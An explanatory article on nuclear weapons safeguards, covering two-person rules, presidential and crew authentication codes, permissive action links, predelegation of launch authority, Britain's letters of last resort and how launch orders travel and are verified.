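# Two-person rules, authentication codes and dual-key controls on nuclear weapons

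## What the procedures are for and how a launch order travels

Two-person rules, authentication codes and dual-key controls are safeguards that nuclear-armed states have built into the storage, handling and release of their weapons. A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical act alone. Authentication is proof that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Under a dual-key arrangement, two governments must each act before either can use the weapon. All of these make a nuclear weapon slower or harder to fire. A convenient name for them is designed friction, meaning deliberate steps that require time, proof, a missing code or another person's consent before anyone can act.

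These steps are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, equipment and links through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them. The whole apparatus serves the president, who alone can order the use of an American nuclear weapon and needs no one else's agreement.

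### Always and never

The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* states the basic requirement that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president has authorized it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. According to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, the political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term scholars use for the tension within the rule, the always/never dilemma.

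It is a dilemma because most measures that serve one half work against the other. Safeguards against unauthorized launch can block a valid order: a lock can jam, the only copy of a code can burn with the headquarters that held it, and the second officer whose consent the rules require may be dead. The spare command posts that would let a president give orders after an attack also add to the places from which a launch could start. One type of Navy aircraft can fire the land-based missiles itself if their underground control centers are out of action. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the two outcomes as opposed but regard the balance between them as essential to credible deterrence. "Never" covers only accidental launches and those without the president's authority, so a rash order from the president,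 if properly given, falls under "always".

To guard against accidents, the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash, fire or lightning strike. A detonation counts if it releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. The parts essential to a detonation sit behind a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy, and two switches, called stronglinks, control the way through. One lets energy through only after a person enters a pattern of pulses that the weapon does not store. The other does so when the weapon senses the motion of its expected flight. The weapon also cannot detonate without a part called the weaklink, which engineers design to fail in a fire before the switches do. The handbook has no comparable figure for deliberate misuse, and it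 is hard to see how anyone could calculate one, because people can look for ways around the safeguards.

### Whom the safeguards are meant to stop

The procedures guard against a technician or officer with legitimate access who decides to act alone, a thief who gets hold of a weapon, someone who forges an order, and a commander with weapons and loyal crews who decides not to wait for one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) addresses these risks in four standards. Accidents must produce no nuclear yield; nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon except on orders from competent authority; nobody may arm or launch one inadvertently; and nobody may gain unauthorized access, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a loss or a launch. The department revised the standards to account for digital threats. This was their first substantive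 change since 1960, according to the Pentagon official Deborah Rosenblum in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

The oldest of these worries is that a commander might use a nuclear weapon without authorization. In July 1948, when Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked about letting the armed forces hold the atomic bombs, Harry Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Knight-Boyle notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, that the bombs of that time had no locks, so anyone who possessed one could set it off. The safeguard was to keep them away from the military. Congress had given custody to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Truman meant to leave it there.

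Civilian custody lasted about a decade. The military held a few dozen of roughly 1,000 weapons when Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, and 90 percent of some 18,000 when he left in 1961. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes the change to many small decisions rather than a single one. Truman sent bomb assemblies without their fissile cores to bases abroad, and then a few complete weapons to Guam. Eisenhower released the matching cores and, later, the largest thermonuclear bombs. The Soviet Union now had the bomb too, and planners wanted to be able to act quickly. The commission's later members fought less hard for custody, and newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon, which left nothing for civilians to hold separately. In a letter to Eisenhower in March 1956, the secretary of defense complained of serious delays in a practice transfer the year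 before, and added that moving the weapons did not imply any authority to use them (Department of Defense, 1956). But officers would now hold bombs they had no authority to use, so something other than civilian custody had to prevent unauthorized use.

### Delay, proof, consent and locks

Designers can do that in four ways. The first is to build in delay. In peacetime, American bombers carry no nuclear weapons, and loading them from nearby bunkers would take 12 to 24 hours (Blair 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). The second is to require proof that an order is authentic. A missile crew compares a code in the incoming order with a code in its own safe, and acts only if the two match. The third is to require consent, so that nobody touches a weapon unless a second qualified person is present who knows the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized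 move. The fourth is to fit a physical lock, such as a permissive action link (PAL), which keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code.

These safeguards address different risks. A lock stops a thief who lacks the code, but not someone who has it. Proof that an order is authentic exposes forgeries, but it doesn't prevent a genuine order that should never have been given. Requiring two people to consent works best against a lone insider and fails if both want the same thing. Delay stops nobody by itself, but it gives other people time to notice, object or change their minds. The land-based missile force has very little time for delay.

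### From warning to launch

The American launch sequence took its present form to handle one case, a surprise missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the warning center in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha (which runs the nuclear forces), and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Blair reports that warning crews then have three minutes to give a first judgment on whether North America is under attack. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can check the satellite data, but only from about ten minutes after launch. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that.

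Officers who doubt the data can still keep the alarm from going further. During the Carter administration, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at night warning that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was preparing to wake the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. Blair, who heard the story from Brzezinski, attributes the false alarm to a defective computer chip.

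If the warning holds up, duty officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president. If the attack looks massive, they would probably connect him immediately. The head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can advise him if someone has reached them. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents in the decade before 2018, the key advisers often did not get notice in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

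The president then decides, usually by choosing from a short menu of prepared strikes in the briefcase that a military aide carries near him. He may ask for something that is not on the menu, but planners would need hours or days to prepare it, and lawyers would review it. The common public estimate is that he has less than ten minutes to decide, a figure the Congressional Research Service takes from outside analysts. Blair describes situations in which the briefing shrinks to thirty seconds and the president has six minutes or less, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates start from about the same half hour and seem to differ mainly in how much of it goes to confirming that the attack is real.

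All of them also assume that he wants to fire the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. The Congressional Research Service notes that he could instead wait to see whether the warheads land before answering, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea may well survive. On paper, this is the longest pause in the procedure. Blair doubts that a president would find it easy to wait, because participants rehearse the quick response in exercises and everyone on the call would expect it of him.

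Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon command center challenges him to identify himself with a code from a card he carries. This check takes seconds and confirms only who is speaking. Officers turn his choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters that contains the war plan, the launch time, the codes that authenticate the order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that sending it takes about one minute, while Blair allows a couple of minutes.

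The crews receive the message within seconds. In an underground launch center, two officers open a safe, compare the sealed code inside with the one in the message, and enter the strike plan's number and the missiles' unlock codes. At the appointed time they turn their keys together, which counts as their crew's vote to launch. The missiles launch when enough crews have voted, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines take about fifteen minutes because the crew must also bring the boat to launch depth and ready the missiles' guidance, although Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* gives a figure of twelve. The usual estimates for each step add up to no more than about thirteen minutes from when the president hears of the attack to when the first land-based missiles launch.

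### Where someone can still refuse

The president alone decides whether to launch, although two people must turn keys at the bottom of this chain. Blair makes an exception for the president when describing the two-person rule. Advisers on the call may argue with the president, but none can veto the order. Contrary to a widespread belief, the secretary of defense does not confirm it.

The remaining check is the duty of every member of the armed forces to disobey an unlawful order. It matters most when no attack is under way and the president calls the command center unprompted, because the officers who take the call have time to ask questions and bring in other people. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that their responsibility is to ask for more information before anything like a refusal. He thought it implausible, though not impossible, that they would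 simply carry out an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, was less comfortable about a president who behaves erratically in the middle of a war, when almost any strike is easier to defend as lawful. The Congressional Research Service also expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Blair is more skeptical, partly because the Pentagon normally sends the message straight to the firing crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same moment. If the head of Strategic Command then tried to cancel it, the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. So a refusal has to come during the conference or in the minute or two while the command center prepares the message, and the ranking officer on duty there is normally a colonel. Kehler and Blair largely agree on how the order travels but disagree about what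 a few officers, trained to obey civilian authority, would do in those minutes, and there is no actual case to settle it. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order, though Knight-Boyle observes that they would have had no obligation to do so.

Officers further down the chain of command have even less room to question an order. A submarine crew that received a launch order with no earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it, according to Blair. Officers in the underground centers can check the code, but they would not know whether an attack was under way and have no way to check why the president gave the order. They are trained to presume that an order from competent authority is legal.

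## Choosing the default when no order arrives: negative and positive control

Every nuclear force needs a default for when orders stop coming. An American missile crew that receives no order does nothing, even if Washington has been destroyed. Some governments have chosen other defaults. The choice determines whether a force sacrifices "always" or "never" when its command system fails.

### Feaver's terms

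Scholars mostly discuss this choice in Peter Feaver's terms. Negative control means the measures, such as coded locks, that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a valid order. Positive control means the measures, such as spare radio links, that ensure someone does use it when a valid order comes. Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so in his 1992–93 article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver proposed a general framework for working out what would shape their command systems.

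He also distinguished assertive control, in which political leaders keep the means of use to themselves, for example by holding back codes or warheads, from delegative control, in which commanders in the field have everything they need to fire. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) connects these terms to negative and positive control. A state that favors negative control ends up with an assertive system, and its weapons "fail safe", meaning they are not fired if the leaders are dead or cut off. A state that favors positive control ends up with a delegative system, and its weapons "fail deadly", because whoever holds them can still use them. Narang separates the ability to fire from the authority to fire, since an officer can have one without the other.

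Failing safe could undermine deterrence. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate that if a force is at risk of failing "impotent", an enemy who thinks a first strike would disable it has a reason to strike early. He also described a "paradox of control". The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds, which the leaders may not know about and which can leave them with less control than the rules suggest.

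### The bombers' "positive control"

The American bomber force had a rule it called "positive control," which is negative control in Feaver's sense. Eisenhower approved it in 1958, according to Burr's *Launch on Warning* (2001). Bombers with nuclear weapons could take off on a warning and fly toward the Soviet Union, but they could pass a set point only if the crew received an order to continue. A crew that heard nothing turned back. The word "positive" seems to refer to the explicit order the crew needed.

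The Air Force's chief of staff explained the reasoning in a 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, which the State Department has published. Warning was poor and decisions were slow, and he expected future radars to pick up false targets. Aircraft that could turn around would let commanders respond to a doubtful warning without starting a war. He had already instructed the bomber commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. Officers could start the flight, but the decision to bomb stayed with higher authority. In tests, the "go" word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft. At that rate, one bomber in twenty would have turned back even though the president had ordered an attack. He expected the rate to approach 100 percent soon.

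Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews who received the order also had to check it with their base and wait for another confirmation, and that commanders could still recall them until they dropped their bombs. Missiles can't be recalled, so all negative control over them has to come before launch. Burr notes that in 1960, planners for the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch missiles based on a warning system alone.

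### What each extra consent costs

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a weapon fires only if five people consent in turn. Each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly consenting to a false order and a 2 percent chance of failing to act on a valid one, because of a missed message, a jammed lock or a refusal. The chance that a false order gets past all five is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. The chance that a valid order gets through is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 percent, so about 9.6 percent of valid orders fail. Requiring a sixth person's consent would make false launches another hundred times rarer but raise the failure rate for valid orders to 11.4 percent.

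A planner could instead require any three of the five. False orders would then get through about once in 100,000 attempts, and valid ones would fail only about once in 13,000. A planner who mainly fears a surprise attack might accept those rates, but one who mainly fears a mutiny probably would not.

All these figures assume that the five people err independently. A clever forgery or a shared belief could instead persuade all five at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happens in one attempt out of a thousand, false orders succeed at about that rate, and adding more people who would fall for the same thing doesn't lower it.

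### Eisenhower's advance delegation

Eisenhower's bomber rule guarded against unauthorized use, but he also worried that a surprise attack would kill him or cut his communications before he could decide anything. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1956) left it to the president to authorize nuclear use in advance, and in May 1957 he did. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions that followed, which went to the heads of the bomber force and the European and Atlantic commands, among others. If there was no time or no way to reach the president, these commanders could use nuclear weapons when the country was under nuclear attack or when a major assault, nuclear or not, threatened a large American force abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as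 a commander could reach the president or a successor.

Eisenhower tried to limit commanders' power to use nuclear weapons without his order. A draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) restricted them to the number and size of weapons that the task required and told them to report any use immediately. According to the National Security Archive, a research group, the rules had hardly changed by 1964. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. Otherwise they had to make every effort to consult him that they could without risking the loss of their forces. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the bomber commander was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If it attacked only American forces abroad, commanders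 could strike the attackers but not the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower thought that giving such authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the instructions. The authority seems to have spread anyway. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington, and that the commander had passed the authority down to officers who were themselves regularly cut off from Hawaii.

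Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), set out the case for and against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In its favor, an enemy can't paralyze the arsenal by killing the president. A commander who follows the advance instructions acts legally, and the president can take back control once communications work again. Relying on the line of succession would be slower and riskier, because the officials in it could die in the same attack and few would be ready to run a nuclear war. Advance instructions also cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war.

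The main objection is that preventing an unauthorized launch comes to depend on the integrity of a few officers. A commander with this authority must be able to issue a launch order that everyone below will accept as genuine, and no coded lock can stand in the way, or the arrangement would fail in the emergency it exists for. One of these officers was Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force for most of the 1950s. He told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

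Instructions written in advance may also fit the actual crisis badly. Until 1968, a plan called Furtherance called in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers then recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. The US government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of the advance authority in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

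### Britain's letters of last resort

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear strike, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, telling the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Each letter lies in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News. The London Economic, citing the historian Peter Hennessy, lists four typical instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, join an ally's command (usually America's or Australia's), or use your own judgment.

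The government has not published the options. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer, the Ministry of Defence said that it had no documents showing them and that nobody keeps old letters once new ones replace them (Pashby, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The following month, the Cabinet Office refused to release the information it holds on the options (Pashby, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*, 2026).

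The system depends on a British submarine carrying everything its crew needs to fire. In Feaver's terms, control is delegative. The letter of last resort adds a decision the prime minister has made in advance, unless it tells the captain to "use your own judgment." An enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying London, and can't rule it out even if the letter forbids it. James Callaghan, who held office in the late 1970s, is the only former prime minister to have said which option he favored, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. He said he would have retaliated, as a last resort and with regret.

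It is hard for a captain to know when to open the letter, because he must judge from silence that the government is gone, and a broken receiver is silent too. The most famous sign captains are said to check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting on long wave, according to Naval Gazing (2026). A letter can also be out of date. One submarine that sailed shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997 was still carrying John Major's letter.

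### Keeping warheads apart

A state can also store its warheads away from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. South Africa went further and kept its six weapons disassembled, so that political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in putting one together. According to Narang's 2019 account, Pakistan keeps its warheads separate from their missiles in peacetime, under central control. An officer who wants to act alone then has no complete weapon to fire. Physical separation also suits states that can't afford elaborate locks and communications.

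The protection lasts only until someone assembles the weapons. Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives the people holding the weapons the ability to fire them, but that states differ in when they do it. China seems to wait until very late in a war, possibly until after it has suffered a nuclear strike. Pakistan would probably do it early in a war with India, because it relies on short-range nuclear missiles to stop an invading army and fears that India would attack its communications. Once those missiles leave for the front, few physical controls may remain, and soldiers with little experience of nuclear weapons would be handling them.

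Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. The logic seems right, but there is little evidence about particular countries. Narang acknowledges that outsiders mostly infer command arrangements from a state's broader strategy, because governments keep them secret.

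### North Korea's automatic retaliation

North Korea put its default into law in September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces and provides for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the system through which he commands them. A small arsenal under one man's command gives an enemy a strong motive to kill him first, and the law is a public warning that killing him would not prevent a nuclear strike.

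The law does not define "automatic." A machine might send the order, or officers might have instructions to fire if they lose contact with Kim. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in response to a similar fear. Narang had already suggested in 2019 that, early in a crisis, North Korea would delegate the ability to use its nuclear weapons. He mentioned rumors that it once ran nuclear command over its cell phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at once. If its communications are anywhere near that fragile, the law is dangerous, because officers could mistake an ordinary breakdown for the attack described in the law. A limited conventional strike on a headquarters might also trigger the automatic response.

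### How the United States measures "always"

The United States tests whether its forces would carry out a valid order, and part of the method is now public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes's institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The estimate covers every step from sending the message to releasing the weapon.

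When feasible, test flights begin with an exercise message so that testers can observe the whole sequence. Twice a year the Air Force also runs simulated launches in which crews turn their keys but no missile leaves its silo. Other tests grade the radio link between airborne command posts and the silos, with green for a link that works 99 percent of the time and red for one below 96 percent.

When planners predict whether a strike would succeed, they leave out the chance that the crew receives the order and acts on it. They estimate a weapon's chance of arriving by multiplying four probabilities: that it survives until launch, works, gets through the enemy's defenses, and doesn't hit terrain on the way. They then multiply the result by the probability of sufficient damage to the target. Hayes illustrates the effect of leaving out the crew with a missile that works 90 percent of the time and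 a crew that receives and acts on a valid order 85 percent of the time. Including the crew lowers the probability from 90 percent to 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85). The services use the crew figures only to find deficiencies and trends.

Adding the missing factor would still not give a reliable overall probability. Each service chooses its own estimation method, and the public text has no rule for how a weak radio link should lower the estimate. The figures are secret, and the tests take place in peacetime. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, argued in 1987 that communications in a nuclear war would change constantly as explosions disturbed radio signals, aircraft flew out of range and generators ran out of fuel. He concluded that no single probability could describe them usefully. Crews would probably also have to improvise, which is hard to rehearse under procedures designed to prevent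 deviation.

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but that he couldn't effectively explain why the system was so resilient. Hayes fears that precise-looking scores could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, but this remains speculation because he gives no example of a president relying on them. Hayes's point about the missing factor is better supported. The scores also cover only one side of the always/never rule, since he describes no corresponding estimate of how often crews would act on a false order.

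## Proving that an order is genuine

A missile crew receives a launch order as a string of characters and never sees or hears the person who gave it. The crew must decide from the characters alone whether the order is genuine. Authentication is meant to keep the crew from accepting a forgery, which would break the "never" half of the always/never rule, or rejecting a valid order, which would break the "always" half.

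### Three codes with different jobs

The American president's nuclear code only confirms who he is. Knight-Boyle calls the belief that it fires the missiles a common misconception. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, distinguishes authenticating codes from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. The American system uses three kinds of code: one to authenticate the president, one to authenticate the message, and one to unlock the weapons.

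| Code | Who compares it | What a match shows | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification code, on the president's card | The Pentagon command center | The caller is the president or a lawful successor | The center has no proof of who is calling |
| Sealed authenticator | The firing crew | The message comes from a command center entitled to send it | The crew must not act on the order |
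| Unlock code | The weapon or its launch equipment | Only that someone has entered the right code | The weapon or missile stays locked |

The president doesn't hold the unlock codes. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), certain circuits in a bomb, or in the launch system of a land-based missile, stay off until they receive the right unlock code.

The president's card is nicknamed the "biscuit" and the crews' sealed cards are nicknamed "cookies", but Lewis and Tertrais report that some people also call the president's card a cookie.

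### The president's card and the football

In January 1962, John F. Kennedy, concerned about Berlin, wanted to know how he would order a nuclear strike in an emergency. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) describes the questions his naval aide wrote out for a meeting with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The aide asked whether Kennedy could give the order without consulting the Pentagon's leaders, what he would say when he called the war room, and how anyone there could prove that the caller was the president. No record of the meeting has surfaced. Afterward, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the secretary of defense to expect random drills to get the war room's staff used to such calls.

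George McNally, a former head of the White House communications office, later compared the solution to "a dollar bill torn in half", with one half at the Pentagon. An order counts only if the president sends the matching half, and a thief who steals one half learns nothing useful from it.

Today the president authenticates an order with the biscuit, a plastic card about the size of an index card. A machine at the National Security Agency, which makes the government's codes, generates the card's characters at random. Some presidents carry the card themselves and others leave it with an aide. To give an order, the president cracks open the card's cover. The duty officer in the Pentagon command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president replies with the letters on the card. According to War on the Rocks, officers take a match as proof that the order comes from the president or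 the next surviving person in the chain of command.

Some accounts say that the reply is often just two letters, such as "Delta-Echo". There are 676 possible pairs (26 × 26), so an impostor who guessed would have about a 1 in 676 chance of being right. That may be secure enough, because an impostor would first have to get onto a secure line and would probably have only one try, with officers listening who expect to hear the president.

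The briefcase that holds the strike options is called the football. Burr (2025) credits the idea to Edward Beach, an aide to Eisenhower, and photographs show naval aides with a locked satchel by 1957. At first it held emergency proclamations ready for signature and documents authorizing nuclear use. A handbook of strike options followed in 1963. The bag then weighed about 30 pounds, and only the military aides knew the combination. According to an early account, it also held launch codes, but the National Security Archive thinks it may have held only what the president needed to identify himself, because the Pentagon kept the launch codes.

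The bag's current contents are secret, and published descriptions conflict. Blair wrote that it holds war plans but no communications gear, while Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment. Lewis and Tertrais think photographs show a portable device in a pocket of the bag, which might explain the disagreement. They also quote Bill Clinton, who told Boris Yeltsin in 1997 that American presidents carry only "the codes and the secure phone".

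Yeltsin suggested in 1994 that both countries give up their briefcases, since modern communications had made them unnecessary. Clinton was reluctant, calling the football a "double check" that only an elected civilian could make the decision. When Yeltsin tried again in 1997, the American diplomat Strobe Talbott said it was better for presidents to keep the devices with them than to assign the function "to a computer somewhere or to anyone else".

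A president's identification codes work only while that person holds office. In January 2021, Donald Trump was in Florida when Joe Biden took the oath in Washington, and each had a nuclear football nearby. Trump's codes reportedly stopped working at noon, when Biden's became active.

Official descriptions have been vague about whether anyone else confirms that an order came from the president. According to a 2016 Congressional Research Service fact sheet quoted by Lewis and Tertrais, the defense secretary might have a role in this, but an officer in the command center could do it instead. The following year's version was vaguer. William Perry, a former defense secretary, has said that the secretary is "not necessarily in that loop".

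### What the crew compares

Once the command center has accepted the caller, it uses a different code to prove to crews, who did not hear the call, that the order is genuine. Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010) quotes a description of how the National Security Agency makes the sealed authenticators, from Douglas Waller's book about a missile submarine. A machine stamps the same random letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seals each card in metal foil, so that nobody sees the code. One card goes aboard the submarine and Strategic Command keeps the other. To send a launch order, officers at Strategic Command break open their card and copy its code into the message. The captain then breaks open the submarine's card and compares the codes.

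Crews do not use the president's code in this comparison. Arms Control Wonk points out that if they had copies of it, any local commander could compromise the whole system by opening his own package. People also make the comparison by eye, so an intruder has no computer to tamper with at that step.

Encryption hides the contents of the Emergency Action Message from an eavesdropper, but the crew relies on a match with the sealed card to decide whether to act. Weaknesses in the cryptography are a separate danger.

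The sealed card protects against several kinds of cheating, of which guessing is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a code has six characters, each drawn at random from 32 symbols. (The real format is secret, so this one is invented.) There are 32⁶, or about 1.07 billion, possible codes. A forger who sends one guess has about one chance in 1.07 billion of being right, and a thousand different guesses raise the chance to only about one in a million. The speed of guessing matters as much as the length of the code. A computer that could test a million codes a second against a machine would try them all in about 18 minutes, but a crew that reads each message by eye would notice something wrong after the first few.

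A forger would do better to record a genuine message and send it again, which engineers call a replay, than to guess the code. A longer code doesn't prevent this, because the recording contains the correct code. The remedy is to use each code only once, because a crew that has already opened and used a card won't accept the same characters again.

Unused codes also must expire, or a thief could wait years to use a stolen one. The codes in South Dakota's Minuteman missile fields had expiration dates. According to the National Park Service, which now runs two of the sites as a museum, crews kept the expired pages in a paper bag for up to a week and then burned them in a hand-cranked drum. Rocks inside the drum broke the ashes into unreadable pieces.

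The foil seal shows if someone has opened a card early, so officers can replace the code before anyone relies on it. The seal can't stop anyone from opening the card, and it helps only if somebody checks it regularly.

The safe keeps one person from getting the card alone. On a missile submarine, Lewis and Tertrais write, the captain and the executive officer each use their own combination to open a double safe that holds the sealed card and the key that fires the missiles. Minuteman crews checked the message before they unlocked the small red safe that held their launch keys, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

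In the early 1990s, a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the American safeguards for George H. W. Bush. It recommended that Strategic Command hold, ashore, the combination to a safe aboard each Trident submarine. Until then, the combination had been available to the captain. According to Arms Control Wonk, the change made an unauthorized launch harder but reduced the captain's ability to fire if communications failed. It is unclear whether this is the safe that Lewis and Tertrais describe.

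### Presidents who lost the card

Popular stories about presidents losing the biscuit, the card that carries their authentication codes, rest on uneven evidence. Arms Control Wonk warns that much of what the public knows about the procedure comes from sensational memoirs.

The Clinton case has the best support, because two people with relevant jobs wrote about it. Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff for much of Clinton's presidency, wrote in his 2010 memoir that the codes were missing for months around 2000, and he blamed an aide. Robert Patterson, who carried the football for a time, had told a similar story in an earlier book but dated it to January 1998. Patterson's book is very hostile to Clinton and contains some small errors. He also places himself in the Oval Office at seven one morning, when Clinton's heavily redacted schedule shows no meeting before nine. Patterson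 may have heard the story secondhand, or Shelton may have misremembered the date. A card probably went missing, but it is much less certain when, for how long and through whose fault.

The story is also hard to reconcile with the common claim that the code changes daily. If the president received a new card every day, nobody could overlook a missing one for months. Perhaps each card carries codes for a longer period, or one of the accounts is wrong.

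Ronald Reagan certainly lost control of his card for a while after a gunman shot him in March 1981. Hospital staff removed his clothes to treat him, and the aide with the football was still at the hotel where the shooting happened. Burr writes that the card turned up in a shoe, whereas Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI recovered it from a hospital trash can.

The story with the least support of the three is that Jimmy Carter sent a suit to the dry cleaner with his card in it. Burr reports it as fact, citing press articles from 2017 and 2018. Knight-Boyle treats it as a rumor and Arms Control Wonk treats it as lore, and none of them names a witness.

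Shelton thought that without the codes the United States would have been unable to retaliate. Arms Control Wonk calls this too simple. The National Security Agency can issue a new code, and the crews' authenticators and unlock codes don't depend on the president's card. But the president would lose the quick way of convincing the command center that an order is genuine, and in a surprise attack even a short delay could matter. In 1981, the vice president had his own nuclear football, a practice that Carter had begun.

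Losing the president's code card is more likely to block a genuine order than to allow a false one. Someone who found the card would still have to contact the command center and pass as the president before anyone canceled the code.

### A valid code on a bad order

Matching codes show the crew that a command center sent the order. The crew assumes that the president gave it, but Blair pointed out that the codes don't prove this, because the Pentagon war room and its alternates hold every code in the message. The crew is therefore trusting the people in the command center to send only orders that the president has given. Arms Control Wonk concludes that a group of senior officials could order a strike without the president, though they would be exceeding their authority and a conspiracy on that scale is almost unthinkable.

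The law and security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed a partial safeguard for orders to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, which no code can do. Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals for adding people to the chain, partly because hackers might one day fake a president's order along with its authentication. He worried that the legal check would become a rubber stamp unless lawyers set firm guidelines beforehand.

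A correct code can accompany a false message, as happened in a false alarm on American radio and television. On the morning of Saturday, February 20, 1971, an operator at the national warning center in Colorado was due to send broadcasters a routine test but loaded the wrong tape. Stations across the country received an emergency notice in the president's name, telling them to stop normal programming at once. The notice carried the codeword "hatefulness", which matched the word in the stations' sealed envelopes for that day, so under the rules the alert was genuine.

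Some stations interrupted their programs, but many others did nothing. Some of these had missed the message or didn't know the procedure. Others noticed that it had arrived at the usual time for the weekly test and guessed correctly that someone had made a mistake. Their inaction spared many listeners a fright, but the same response to a real warning would have kept it off the air.

The codeword also made the mistake harder to undo. The center's first cancellation messages lacked the proper codeword, so stations following their instructions had no reason to trust the messages. The center took about 40 minutes to send a correct cancellation, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

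The broadcasters could look at a clock or telephone a colleague, but missile crews have fewer ways to check an order. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) mentions a submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. He could do so only because he would know that the order was out of place. In a crisis, even an irrational order could look like the one the crew had been expecting, and Lewis and Tertrais think a crew might well carry it out.

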